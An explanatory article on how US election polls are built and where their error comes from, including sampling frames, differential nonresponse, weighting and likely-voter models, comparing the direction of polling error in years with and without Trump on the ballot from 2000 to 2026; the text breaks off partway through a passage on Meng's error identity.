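# Polling Error When a Particular Candidate Is on the Ballot, and Partisan Skew in Survey Samples

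## How election polls are made and how their error is measured

A pre-election poll asks a sample of people how they intend to vote and uses their answers to estimate how the whole electorate will vote. Polling error is the difference between that estimate and the official count. In the United States, polls understated support for the Republican Donald Trump in all three presidential elections in which he ran, starting in 2016. They were close to unbiased on average in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, and understated support for Democrats in the 2026 midterms. Each proposed explanation for this pattern attributes it to a particular step in making a poll.

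Americans elect a president every four years, and because the contest runs state by state, pollsters concentrate on a few closely divided "swing states". *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*, by Pasek, Mercer and colleagues on a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, lists seven for 2024: Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Midterm elections fall halfway through the president's term and fill the House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and most governorships. Few pollsters survey individual House districts, so national polls ask which party's candidate the respondent will support for the House, a question known as the "generic ballot".

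### From a list of voters to a published margin

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of error, besides random sampling error, that affect nearly all surveys: frame, nonresponse, measurement and specification error. They enter at different stages of a survey.

The first stage is the sampling frame, the list from which a pollster draws people to contact. Marist Poll's *Methodology* (2026) documents a national survey of October 19 and 20, 2026, two weeks before the midterms. Marist's frame was a database of registered voters from the data company L2. The pollsters drew their telephone sample at random from this database and their online sample from commercial survey panels whose members a contractor had matched to it. They ended with 1,289 registered voters: 282 by live telephone interview, 740 by text message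 and 267 online. Frame error arises when the list and the electorate differ. Marist's telephone sample covered only the contiguous states, which left out Alaska and Hawaii. Some pollsters combine frames to reach voters that one list would miss. For a July survey of Democratic primary voters in Wisconsin, the Marquette Law School Poll (2026) took 176 respondents from the state's registration list and 231 from a panel recruited through postal addresses.

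Most people a pollster tries to reach never answer. The New York Times and Siena College are unusual in publishing their contact figures. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) examines a Times/Siena national poll from the summer of 2024, in which callers tried to reach more than 113,000 voters and completed 1,532 interviews, a response rate of about 1.4%. A low response rate does not by itself cause nonresponse error, which arises when supporters of one candidate answer at a lower rate than supporters of the other.

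The questionnaire can also introduce error among people who respond. Measurement error comes from the instrument, such as the wording or order of the questions. Specification error occurs when respondents take a question to mean something the pollster did not intend. Election polls have a further difficulty of their own, because respondents report a present intention but vote later. In *Survey of U.S. Likely Voters*, for example, Cluverius and Castro-Cornejo (2026) use a typical form of the generic ballot question, asking which party's candidate respondents would choose if the House election were held today.

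Next the pollster weights the sample, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known totals for the population. Marist weighted by age, gender, income, race and education, and adjusted the regions for turnout in similar elections. Among likely voters, 28% of college graduates approved of Trump's performance as president, compared with 50% of people without a degree. Graduates made up 47% of the weighted sample, so overall approval was 0.47 × 28 + 0.53 × 50, or 40%. If graduates had instead been 60% of the people who answered, the raw figure would have been 37%, and the pollster would have restored it to 40% by counting each graduate as 0.78 of a respondent and each non-graduate as 1.33. This correction works only if the graduates who answered resemble those who did not. If their politics differ, the sample can match the population on every weighting variable and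 still favor one party.

The last stage is the likely-voter model, the rule or statistical model pollsters use to decide which respondents count as voters, or how much each counts. Marist weighted each respondent according to an estimated probability of voting. Marquette's final poll of the 2026 race for governor of Wisconsin used a simpler rule, defining likely voters as those who said they were certain to vote (Conway, 2026, *Marquette Law School Poll finds Crowley at 51%, Tiffany 44%*). Charniak (2026), in *Crowley opens slim margin over Tiffany in final Marquette poll before election*, reports that the Democrat, David Crowley, led the Republican, Tom Tiffany, by 47% to 44% among all 818 registered voters. Counting only the 668 likely voters widened his lead from three points to seven, at 51% to 44%.

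Marquette's August survey of the same race, published by Marquette Today (2026), also found different margins for the two groups, with a 44–44 tie among registered voters and a five-point Democratic lead among likely voters. Nationally, in SSRS's *New Marquette Law School Poll national survey* (2025), the Democratic lead for Congress was five points among registered voters and nine among those certain to vote. If the people who say they are certain to vote differ in their preferences from the people who turn out, that difference becomes error in the published margin. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues treat this as a form of frame error, since the pollster has in effect drawn up the wrong list of voters.

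### Signed and absolute error

The margin is the Democratic share of the vote minus the Republican share, in percentage points. Signed error is the poll's margin minus the election's margin, so a positive number means the poll was too favourable to Democrats. Absolute error is the size of that difference, regardless of direction.

If a Republican wins an election by 50% to 48%, the margin, measured as the Democrat's share minus the Republican's, is −2 points. A poll that had the Democrat ahead by 49.5% to 48.5% overstated the Democrat's share by 1.5 points and understated the Republican's by the same amount. Its margin of +1 was therefore 3 points too high, a signed error of +3. A second poll that had the Republican ahead by 51% to 47% had a margin of −4 and a signed error of −2. Across the two polls, the average absolute error is 2.5 points and the average signed error is +0.5.

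Both averages are needed because the signed one can be near zero when polls miss badly in opposite directions. When the two are almost equal, nearly all the polls missed in the same direction. This happened with national presidential polls in the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign, for which Pasek and colleagues found a signed error of 2.5 points and an absolute error of 2.6.

Some studies measure polling error on one candidate's share of the vote, and others measure it on the margin between candidates. Errors measured on share are half as large as errors measured on the margin, so a reader who misses the difference can easily conclude that polls were accurate in a year when they were not.

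### What the stated margin of error covers

Even with a perfect list and a perfect response rate, a poll would have some error, because a random sample differs from the population by chance. The "margin of error" that pollsters publish covers only this sampling error. For a simple random sample of *n* people, in which a share *p* supports a candidate, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so quadrupling the sample size halves the margin. With 800 respondents and an even race, the margin is 3.5 points, which means that about 95 of every 100 such samples would land within 3.5 points of the true share.

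Weighting widens the margin of error, because a sample in which some people count more than others carries less information than its size suggests. Marist reports a design effect of 1.82, the factor by which weighting multiplied the variance of its estimates. The simple formula gives a margin of 2.7 points for 1,289 people, and multiplying that by the square root of 1.82 gives the 3.7 points that Marist published. Many pollsters have left out this adjustment. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that including it would raise the margin by about 30% for some leading polls.

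A poll's published margin of error applies to one candidate's share, and it nearly doubles for the gap between two candidates. Marquette's final Wisconsin poll had a margin of error of 4.7 points among likely voters, or about 9 points for the gap, so Crowley's seven-point lead was within sampling error.

The formula for the margin of error leaves out frame, nonresponse, measurement and specification error. Dominitz and Manski show how large the error from nonresponse could be, using the Times/Siena poll with the 1.4% response rate. Among respondents who chose between Trump and Joe Biden, 54.4% chose Trump, and the stated margin of error was 2.8 points. If nothing is known about the people who did not respond, Trump's true share could be anywhere from 0.7%, if all of them preferred Biden, to 99.4%, if all of them preferred Trump. Interviewing more people at the same response rate would not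 narrow that range.

Nobody believes either extreme, and Dominitz and Manski narrow the range using partial knowledge of the non-respondents. But this requires assumptions that cannot be tested with the sample, because they concern people who never answered. A poll's mean squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias, and only the variance shrinks as the sample grows.

### Total error in 4,221 polls

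The size of the omitted errors can be estimated for election polls because, unlike most surveys, they can be compared with a true answer, the election result. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues collected 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. For each poll, they took the Republican's share among respondents who chose one of the two major parties and subtracted the Republican's share of the two-party vote. The root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss, was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what most stated margins of error imply. Because this measures error in one party's share, the error in the margin between the two candidates is about 7 points.

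| State-level race | Polls | Elections | Root mean square error | Expected from random sampling alone | Results inside the 95% range | Average shared error, in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 1,646 | 241 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 73% | 2.1 |
| Governor | 1,079 | 188 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 74% | 2.3 |
| President | 1,496 | 179 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.2 |

*Errors are in percentage points of the Republican share of the two-party vote.*

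Presidential polls were the most accurate. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because turnout is easier to predict in presidential races and pollsters spend more on them. Pasek and colleagues, however, argue that midterm electorates are more predictable because they contain fewer occasional voters.

Across the whole period, the polls' errors centred on zero, with no lasting tilt to either party. This could happen if polls were unbiased but noisy, each missing in its own direction. It could also happen if all the polls of a given race missed in the same direction, some races' polls leaning Democratic and others' Republican, so that the leans cancelled only over many elections. To distinguish between these explanations, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues averaged the polls within each race and compared the averages with simulated ones. Polls simulated as random samples gave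 averages much closer to the election results than the real averages were. Doubling the variance of the simulated polls still did not reproduce the real spread, particularly for Senate and governors' races, so noise alone could not explain the errors.

They then fitted a model that estimates the two parts separately. It treats poll *i* of race *r* as a draw from a normal distribution with mean *p*ᵢ and variance *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*n*ᵢ + τ²ᵣ, where the first term is ordinary sampling variance and the second is extra noise among polls of that race. The mean follows

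logit(*p*ᵢ) = logit(*v*ᵣ) + αᵣ + βᵣ*t*ᵢ,

where *v*ᵣ is the election result, *t*ᵢ is the poll's timing relative to election day, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The term αᵣ carries the shared error, the part common to all polls of the race, and βᵣ lets it drift as the election approaches. The last column of the table gives the model's estimates. They are about as large as the sampling error itself. They also showed no consistent trend over the years, although typical telephone response rates fell from 36% in 1998 to 9% in 2012.

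"Twice the stated margin" describes those polls but is a poor rule for judging a new one. In the comments on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on the blog of Andrew Gelman, one of the four researchers, a reader objected that bias does not scale with sample size. A huge sample from an opt-in panel may have a large total error despite its tiny stated margin, while a small, careful survey may have a wide stated margin and a small total error. Gelman agreed that treating the factor of two as a general principle would be problematic.

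The estimates may also be too high. Tierney and Volfovsky (2023), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, note that a poll taken three weeks early can be right on the day and look wrong later because voters changed their minds. They modeled opinion as changing from day to day and ending at the actual result, and concluded that earlier estimates of bias had been too extreme by 10% for presidential races and 25% for Senate races. Estimates of the extra noise shrank much more. Reducing the Senate figure in the table by a quarter would leave roughly 1.6 points of shared error in a candidate's vote share, or about 3 points in the margin, which is still enough for polls to show the wrong candidate ahead in a close race.

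### Why an average of polls keeps shared error

Forecasters and news organisations average polls to reduce chance error. The error in each poll's margin is *b* + *e*, where *b* is the same for every poll of the race and *e* is that poll's own chance error. Averaging *k* independent polls divides the typical size of the chance error by √*k* but does not change *b*.

Suppose that *b* is 3 points and the chance error has a standard deviation of 4 points. A single poll then has a root mean square error of √(3² + 4²), or 5 points. An average of 16 polls has an error of about 3.2 points, and an average of 100 polls about 3.03. The first few polls reduce the error most, because averaging shrinks the chance error but leaves *b* unchanged. With 100 polls, a range calculated from sampling error alone would extend less than a point either way, although the average would still be off by about 3 points.

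Polls share errors because pollsters use similar methods. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues point to overlapping sampling frames that miss the same hard-to-reach people, similar likely-voter screens, and common methods of correcting for nonresponse. Respondents who misreport their intentions would also mislead every pollster in the same way. Bias was also correlated across offices, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.50 for different types of races in the same state and year.

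*b* distorts estimates of change over time less than estimates of a candidate's level of support. If *b* stays constant through a campaign, it cancels out when one month's average is subtracted from the next, so polls can track a candidate's rise accurately even when they get the level wrong. Before the election, agreement among polls is not evidence that *b* is small, because polls that all lean three points towards one party cluster as tightly as polls with no lean.

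## The direction of poll error in years with and without Trump on the ballot

Pasek and colleagues provide the most consistent figures for the direction of polling error in recent elections because they applied the same rules to each year. They took the public polls that finished interviewing in the last two weeks of the campaign, pooled the offices from president to House, and compared each poll's margin with the result. The signed error was +3.1 points in 2016, +0.1 in 2018, +4.6 in 2020, −0.6 in 2022 and +2.7 in 2024.

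Other databases agree about the presidential years but not about the midterms. *So, how did the polls do in 2024?*, from forecaster Nate Silver's newsletter Silver Bulletin, shows polls leaning towards Democrats by 3 points in 2016, 4.7 in 2020 and 2.9 in 2024. It shows a slight lean towards Republicans in 2018 and a small one towards Democrats in 2022, the opposite sign to Pasek and colleagues. Silver's former site, FiveThirtyEight, also found a slight Democratic lean in 2022, according to Mediaite's *‘Congrats to the Pollsters!’*. A third database, from G. Elliott Morris, who publishes the newsletter Strength In Numbers and sat on the task force with Pasek, shows polls leaning towards Democrats in every cycle from 2014 to 2024 (*The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, 2026).

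| Year | Trump on the ballot | Pasek and colleagues | Silver Bulletin | Morris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Yes | +3.1 | +3.0 | positive |
| 2018 | No | +0.1 | slightly negative | positive |
| 2020 | Yes | +4.6 | +4.7 | positive |
| 2022 | No | −0.6 | slightly positive | positive |
| 2024 | Yes | +2.7 | +2.9 | positive |
| 2026 | No | – | – | −3.5 |

*Average signed error over all offices, in points of margin. Positive errors mean that polls were too favourable to Democrats.*

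The databases differ in ways that can easily move an average by a point. Silver Bulletin and Morris use polls from the last three weeks of a campaign instead of the last two. Silver Bulletin also divides each poll's weight by the square root of the number of polls its pollster conducted for that type of race, so a firm's 16 Senate polls together count as four. When the average error is within a point of zero, these choices can determine which party it appears to favor, and the safest reading of 2018 and 2022 is that polls had no clear lean.

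The 2022 polls had little overall lean but still missed the result in some races by several points. Pasek and colleagues found that Senate polls that year had an absolute error of 4.8 points and a signed error of −1.2, with misses in both directions. In 2024 the absolute error was smaller, at 3.3 points, and the signed error was larger, at +2.4. Axios' *How most late-cycle polls actually performed* (2022) compared nearly 250 polls with early returns in 20 statewide races. Republicans beat the polls by seven to eight points in Florida's races for governor and senator, while in Georgia the polling averages for the same two offices were off by less than a point.

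### The 2026 midterms

In 2026, polls understated Democrats overall for the first time since 2012. Morris compared final polling averages with results in the national House vote and in individual races with at least 95% of votes reported, and found that Democrats beat the averages by 3.5 points. The typical error in elections since 1998, regardless of direction, has been about 2.8 points. Democrats did better than their polls in 18 of 22 Senate contests.

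Generic-ballot polls underestimated the Democratic lead by about 5 points. Silver Bulletin's final average put the lead at 8.9 points (Rothschild, 2026, *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*). The day after the election, analysts expected the party to win the House vote by about 13 points. The lead grew as states counted more ballots, reaching 13.7 points in the provisional totals of November 12 (King, 2026, *Democrats win biggest midterm vote share since Watergate*) and 14.2 points by December 2 (Political Wire, 2026, *Democrats’ National Lead Keeps Growing*). The signed error based on the December 2 count was 8.9 − 14.2, or −5.3 points, so the miss was more than a point larger than the first assessments suggested. The comparison is slightly loose because the generic ballot is one national question, while the House vote is a sum of separate district contests between named candidates.

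The Pew Research Center reached a similar conclusion from 27 races for senator and governor. *Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins* (2026) summarises its first analysis, which used the results available on November 4. Democrats had beaten their polling averages by at least two points in 23 of the 27 races, and by about four points on average. One exception was Pennsylvania, where polls overstated Governor Josh Shapiro's winning margin of about 22 points by less than three. Keeter's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026), written when counting was nearly complete in most states, kept the main finding that polls had the direction of the election right but understated the Democratic advantage.

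Some of the largest errors were in the South. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, compared RealClearPolling's averages with the count on the day after the election. In the Texas Senate race, the Democrat led by 2.6 points in the average and by 12.1 in the count. Georgia's Democratic senator, Jon Ossoff, led by 8.6 in the average and by 18 in the count. Two averages had the wrong candidate ahead. The Republican governor of Texas led by 2.3 points in the average but lost by 7.1, and the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina led by 2.6 but lost by 4.4.

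Commentators disagree about how large the 2026 polling error was by historical standards. Kellner (2026), in *Where America’s pollsters got the mid-terms wrong*, calls the national gap the largest of any presidential or midterm election this century. Morris ranks 2026 as the fourth-largest miss since 1998, behind 2020, 1998 and 2016, and Morris and Nir (2026), in *How the polls underestimated the Democrats*, reject the claim that it was the worst performance ever. Much of the disagreement comes from which polls they average. Kellner uses only national polls, where the error was about 5 points, while Morris adds individual races, where it was closer to 3. Morris's figure better describes 2026 polls in general because it covers more of them.

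The lean also varied widely across firms. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, checked the final polls of five organisations in six Senate races that forecasters had rated toss-ups. The average absolute error ranged from 2.1 points for the New York Times and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson, and every miss of more than five points understated the Democrat. AtlasIntel, an online pollster, had an average error of 2.4 points in those races, and its last national poll had Democrats ahead by 14.1, almost exactly the eventual margin. In 2024 it overstated Democrats by an average of only 0.1 points, according to Silver Bulletin. Pollsters could therefore in principle have avoided error in both directions, but 86 firms published polls in the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign, and one or two of that many could do well in both elections by luck.

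### Presidential polls since 2000

The five elections from 2016 to 2024 include too few without Trump on the ballot to establish which direction polls normally err. Pasek and colleagues also give separate figures for national and state presidential polls going back to 2000.

| Year | State signed error | National signed error | State absolute error | National absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
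| 2000 | −1.7 | −3.3 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| 2004 | +1.1 | +1.4 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 2008 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 2012 | −1.9 | −3.0 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 2016 | +3.3 | +1.0 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| 2020 | +4.0 | +3.7 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| 2024 | +2.6 | +2.5 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The national errors of the Trump years were not unusually large. Polls understated the Democratic candidate by 3.3 points in 2000 and 3.0 in 2012, more than they understated Trump in 2016 or 2024. In 2016 national polls were close to the result, and most of the error was in state polls. In 2024 state polls had their smallest absolute error since 1944. Part of that improvement came from where pollsters worked, since 190 of the 291 state polls were in the seven swing states, where the signed error was +2.0, compared with +3.6 elsewhere.

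The polls erred in the same direction three times in a row. Franklin & Marshall College Poll's *Polling in the 2022 PA Midterms*, written before the third miss, says that national polls going back to the 1960s had never erred towards one party more than twice in a row. The run alone is still weak evidence of a special cause, because 15 tosses of a fair coin, one for each presidential election from 1964 to 2020, will contain a run of three or more about 94% of the time. Any stronger case has to rest on the size of the errors.

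State polls provide the strongest evidence of a link between Trump's candidacy and polling error. Their signed errors in the Trump years were +3.3, +4.0 and +2.6, an average of +3.3. In the four earlier elections they were −1.7, +1.1, +0.2 and −1.9, an average of −0.6. All three Trump-year errors were higher than any of the other four. A permutation test assumes that Trump's candidacy had no connection with polling error, so that any three of the seven elections were equally likely to be his. Only one of the 35 possible sets of three elections contains the three highest errors, so the probability of this split under that assumption is 1 in 35, or about 3%.

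National polls separate the Trump years from the other years less well, because the error was higher in 2004 than in 2016. The errors in the three Trump years add up to +7.2. Of the 35 possible sets of three years, only one other (2004, 2020 and 2024) has a higher total, so the probability that a randomly chosen set would have a total at least as high as the Trump years is 2 in 35, or about 6%.

Both probabilities overstate the evidence because the comparison was chosen after the errors were known. People began to suspect a Trump effect after polls understated him in 2016 and 2020, so those two elections are not an independent test of it. In the general elections since then, the errors over all offices were about −0.6 in 2022, +2.7 in 2024 and −3.5 in 2026. The highest was in 2024, the Trump year, as we would expect if the effect were real, but this would happen by chance one time in three.

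The result also depends on the starting year. Pasek and colleagues note that presidential polls also overstated Democrats in 1964, 1980 and 1996, and a state-level error above +2.6 in any of those years would end the clean separation between years with and without Trump. The test also treats elections as independent, although pollsters reuse many of their methods from one campaign to the next. A fault that they only half corrected after 2020 would have produced an error in 2024 whoever the Republicans nominated.

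### Trump or the presidential electorate

Since 2016, Trump has been on the ballot in every presidential election and no midterm. A presidential election brings out many people who skip midterms. Perhaps polls mismeasure these occasional voters in every presidential election, and Trump's presence on the ballot makes no difference.

The elections before 2016 count against the simplest version of this explanation, in which presidential electorates always produce a polling lean towards Democrats. Over the four presidential elections from 2000 to 2012, the average error was slightly towards Republicans, at −0.6 in state polls and about −1.3 in national ones. The larger set of state polls that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues examined, from 1998 to 2014, had no lasting lean towards either party.

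A more plausible version requires a change between 2012 and 2016. For instance, occasional voters may have moved towards the Republicans, or the Republicans among them may have become less willing to answer surveys. This is hard to separate from a Trump effect, because Trump could have caused the change by attracting occasional voters to the party. The main difference between the two explanations is whether the lean should persist after he leaves. It should disappear with a different nominee if the cause is Trump's own candidacy, but return in the next presidential election if the cause is a change in the party's voters.

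Brookings' *The polls underestimated Trump’s support—again* (2024) says the effect may disappear when Trump leaves politics, but that it is safer to assume he has transformed the Republican Party so that it now has more voters whom pollsters struggle to detect. Pasek and colleagues leave the question open. The first direct test will be the 2028 presidential election, in which the Constitution's two-term limit bars Trump from running.

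The 2026 midterms do little to settle whether Trump's presence on the ballot or presidential-year turnout explains the Democratic lean in polls. Silver Bulletin wrote in early 2025 that if Trump was the problem, polls in 2026 and 2028 might be free of that lean. The 2026 polls were free of it, but the turnout explanation also predicts no such lean in a midterm. Neither explanation predicts the 3.5-point error towards Republicans, which Morris blames mainly on likely-voter models. The result does rule out the view that low response rates make a permanent Democratic lean unavoidable in modern polls. It also weakens the impression left by 2018 and 2022 that polls reliably have little lean when Trump is not on the ballot.

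### Errors in other races on the same ballot

In 2024, polls also understated support for Republicans in contests where Trump was not a candidate. In 2026, polls overstated Republican support, and the error was again similar across offices.

| Race | Polls in 2024 | Signed error in 2024 | Signed error in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President, national | 60 | +2.5 | – |
| President, states | 291 | +2.6 | – |
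| Senate | 197 | +2.4 | −3.3 |
| Governor | 27 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| House | 28 | +4.9 | −3.3 |
| Generic ballot | – | – | about −5 |

*Figures for 2024 are from Pasek and colleagues and those for 2026 from Morris.*

The Senate figure for 2024 is the most informative, because it comes from 197 polls of 27 races and nearly equals the error in state presidential polls. The figures for governors and the House come from fewer than 30 polls each. A few very large misses raised the average error in governors' races, where the median was only +1.7. Silver Bulletin, which weights polls differently, calculates a lean of about three points in presidential, Senate and House polls and two in polls for governor.

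The same thing happened more strongly in 2020. The signed error over all offices was +4.6 points, compared with +3.7 for national presidential polls and +4.0 for state ones. Polls of the other races must therefore have leaned further towards Democrats, on average, than polls of Trump's own race. Their absolute errors were also larger, at 6.0 points for the Senate and 7.3 for governors, against 4.8 for state presidential polls.

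The 2024 figures fit a problem with samples or likely-voter models much better than they fit respondents' unwillingness to tell an interviewer that they supported Trump. If Trump's supporters were missing from the sample, or if likely-voter models gave them too little weight, polls would understate every Republican on the ballot, because few voters now split their ticket between parties. If the sample was sound and some respondents were simply hiding their support for Trump, they could still have named the Republican Senate candidate without embarrassment, and the Senate polls would have been about right.

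Polling errors in other races do not rule out an explanation specific to Trump. Someone who hides support for Trump may also hide support for other Republicans to keep the story consistent, and someone who decides on Trump in the last week may choose the rest of the Republican ticket at the same time. The 2024 errors extended to down-ballot races, as polling errors usually do. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found errors shared across offices in polls up to 2014, before Trump's candidacy.

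Across all contests in 2024, Pasek and colleagues found that polls had the Democratic share of the vote almost exactly right, with an average error of −0.04 points, but understated the Republican share by 2.7 points. They read this as a sign that polls had too few Republicans rather than too many Democrats. Brookings found the same pattern in FiveThirtyEight's final national average, which had Kamala Harris at 48%, close to the actual result, and Trump at 46.8%, at least three points too low.

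That inference is uncertain because polls include undecided respondents and election results do not. Harris and Trump together had 94.8% in the FiveThirtyEight average, which left 5.2% for minor candidates and the undecided. If the undecided had divided evenly, both candidates would have finished above their polling numbers, but Harris did not. Either nearly all of the undecided voted for Trump, or the polls had slightly too many Harris supporters among those who had already chosen, and her gains from the undecided offset the excess. The shares alone are not enough to distinguish late decisions from a skewed sample.

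### Elections that do not fit

Trump has also been on the ballot in Republican primaries. Signed error as defined here does not apply to them, because a primary has no margin between Democrats and Republicans. The nearest equivalent is whether polls understated Trump's lead over his Republican rivals. In the 2024 New Hampshire primary, polls overstated his lead over Nikki Haley, his last major opponent. Final averages put it in the high teens, and he won by 11 points.

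This case calls for caution because primary polls have the largest errors of any type. Silver Bulletin attributes this to voters who like several candidates and switch easily between them, and to low turnout that is hard to predict. In 2024, polling error was below its usual level in every type of race except primaries. Still, polls can evidently measure Trump's support, or even exaggerate it, when the electorate consists mostly of people interested enough to vote in a primary. This is some evidence against the idea that his supporters conceal their choice wherever his name appears.

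Polls understated Republicans in the 2014 midterms, before Trump had entered politics as a candidate and with no presidential race on the ballot, so neither Trump nor presidential turnout can explain that error. Silver Bulletin cites 2012 and 2014 as an example of how unpredictably the direction used to change, since polls understated Democrats in the first year and Republicans in the second. In Morris's ranking, the 2014 error was smaller than the 3.5 points of 2026, but it could still have been about as large as the 2024 error. If other causes led polls to understate Republicans in 2014, they could also have contributed to later errors.

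In November 2025, with Trump in office but not on the ballot, polls of the Virginia and New Jersey governor's races missed badly in the other direction, underestimating the Democrats. *How Polls Undercounted Democratic Support on Tuesday* (Draeger, 2025) gives the final RealClearPolitics average in Virginia as a 10.2-point lead for the Democrat, Abigail Spanberger. She won by about 14 points, according to Morris (2025), for a signed error of about −4. Newser's *Pollsters Didn't See the Democratic Wave Coming* (2025) reports that the Democrat in New Jersey, Mikie Sherrill, led by 3 points in the final average and won by 13, for an error of about −10.

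Virginia polls understated Democrats in all three statewide contests, not just the governor's race, according to an analysis reproduced by The Democratic Strategist (2025). The errors were more mixed in New York City's mayoral election, where polls that offered three candidates overstated the winning margin of the Democrat, Zohran Mamdani, and polls that offered two understated it. The two governor's races were the last statewide tests without Trump on the ballot before the midterms, and polls understated Democrats by a sizeable amount in both. A few races in two states are a small sample, but the national error a year later was in the same direction.

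Research on other countries has focused more on the size of polling errors than on whether they repeatedly favor one side. The broadest study, *Election polling errors across time and space* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2018), covers more than 30,000 national polls from 351 elections in 45 countries between 1942 and 2017, and found no general increase in error in recent years. The best-known parallel to the American pattern is in Britain, where the final polls badly understated the Conservatives in 1992 and 2015. In 1992, most polls had Labour level or narrowly ahead, but the Conservatives won by more than seven points. In 2015, the polls showed a tie, and the Conservatives won by about seven. The party had different leaders in those two elections, so a recurring error of this kind can be tied to a party's voters rather than to one candidate. It is also not permanent, since British polls overstated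 the Conservative lead in 2017.

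## How unequal response rates shift a poll's result

Polls can underrepresent a party's supporters in one election after another because those supporters answer a little less often than other people. Survey researchers call this differential nonresponse. It can happen even when respondents are honest and the questions are sound, and the gap in response rates can be far too small for a pollster to notice.

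### From response rates to a false lead

Suppose that a share *p* of voters supports the Republican and everyone else supports the Democrat. A pollster contacts voters at random, and Republicans answer at rate *r* and Democrats at rate *d*. Of all the people contacted, a fraction *p* × *r* are Republicans who answer, and a fraction (1 − *p*) × *d* are Democrats who answer. Dividing the first fraction by the second gives the odds of Republican support in the sample, meaning the number of Republicans for each Democrat:

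odds in the sample = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *r*/*d*

The odds in the sample are therefore the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two response rates. *Modeling Differential Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (Little and Gelman, 1997) uses an equivalent formula based on *r*/(*r* + *d*), which equals 0.5 when both sides respond at the same rate.

If a pollster contacts 50,000 supporters of each candidate in a tied race, and 1.0% of the Republicans and 1.1% of the Democrats answer, the sample contains 500 Republicans and 550 Democrats. The Democrat appears to lead by 4.8 points, 52.4% to 47.6%, although the race is tied and only one more Democrat per thousand responded.

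Only the ratio of the rates matters, so rates of 10% and 11% would give the same false lead. In a close race, the error in the margin is about half the relative difference between the rates. If nonresponse were the only cause, which this arithmetic cannot establish, the average error of 2.7 points across all offices in 2024 would require Republicans to respond at a rate only about 5% lower than Democrats. The 4.6-point error in 2020 would require a rate about 9% lower, and the 3.5-point error in 2026 would require Democrats to respond at a rate about 7% lower than Republicans.

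As response rates fall, a smaller absolute difference between the parties' rates produces the same error. When 1% of people answer, a Republican response rate 5% lower than the Democratic rate means one missing respondent for every 2,000 Republicans contacted. At the 36% response rate typical of telephone polls in 1997, it means one for every 56. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found no upward trend in errors up to 2014, even though response rates had collapsed. After weighting, the ratio between the parties' response rates apparently stayed close to 1.

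### Why a perfectly weighted sample can still lean

Weighting corrects for differences in response rates between groups, but not within them. Suppose 60% of voters have no degree and 60% of them support Trump, while the other 40% are graduates and 40% of them support Trump. Trump then has 52% of the vote and leads by 4 points.

If graduates answer polls at twice the rate of other voters, but Trump's supporters and opponents within each education group answer at the same rate, the raw sample has too many graduates. It shows Trump behind by 2.9 points, and weighting on education restores his 4-point lead exactly.

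Now suppose education doesn't affect response rates, but Trump voters in both groups answer at 0.9 times the rate of other voters. Among people without a degree, Trump's true odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The odds among respondents are 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, or a 57.4% share. The same calculation for graduates gives 37.5%.

| Group | Share of electorate | Trump's true share | Trump's share among respondents |
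|---|---|---|---|
| Without a degree | 60% | 60.0% | 57.4% |
| Graduates | 40% | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| Total, weighted on education | 100% | 52.0% | 49.5% |

The weighted poll shows Trump behind by about 1 point, for a signed error of about +5. Weighting barely changes the result, since the raw sample had him behind by 1.3 points. The pollster also has no warning of the error, because people without a degree make up 59.5% of the raw sample, almost exactly their share of the electorate.

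When both problems occur together, weighting can look more successful than it is. If graduates respond twice as often as non-graduates, and Trump voters respond at 0.9 times the rate of others, Trump trails by 8.1 points in the raw sample. Weighting cuts that deficit to 1.1 points, but the poll still shows the wrong candidate ahead.

Weighting can also make a poll less accurate. If graduates respond at twice the rate of non-graduates, but Trump voters respond at 1.1 times the rate of other voters with the same education, the two skews partly cancel and Trump leads by 1.9 points in the raw sample. Weighting on education removes only the skew against him, which raises his lead to 8.6 points, further from the true lead of 4.

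Adding more demographic variables helps only if they separate the people who answer from the people who don't. A more elaborate method, multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), uses a statistical model to estimate support in thousands of small groups, then combines the estimates according to each group's size in the population. It still assumes that respondents in each group vote like the non-respondents. The main argument for weighting on party and past vote is that they are more closely related than demographics to the choice the poll measures.

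Weighting often removes only part of a skew. *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data* (Metrick and Wang, 2026) describes Little and Gelman's estimates for CBS telephone polls before the 1988 election. In an evenly divided state, supporters of the Republican, George H. W. Bush, would have made up 53.4% of respondents. Weighting reduced this to 51.5%, still a false Republican lead of 3 points. Metrick and Wang estimate that design weights removed only about 62% of a much larger skew, this one against Republicans, in a 2020 academic survey.

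### Meng's identity and effective sample size

The odds formula describes one cause of error. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an identity that holds for any sample, however the pollster obtained it:

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

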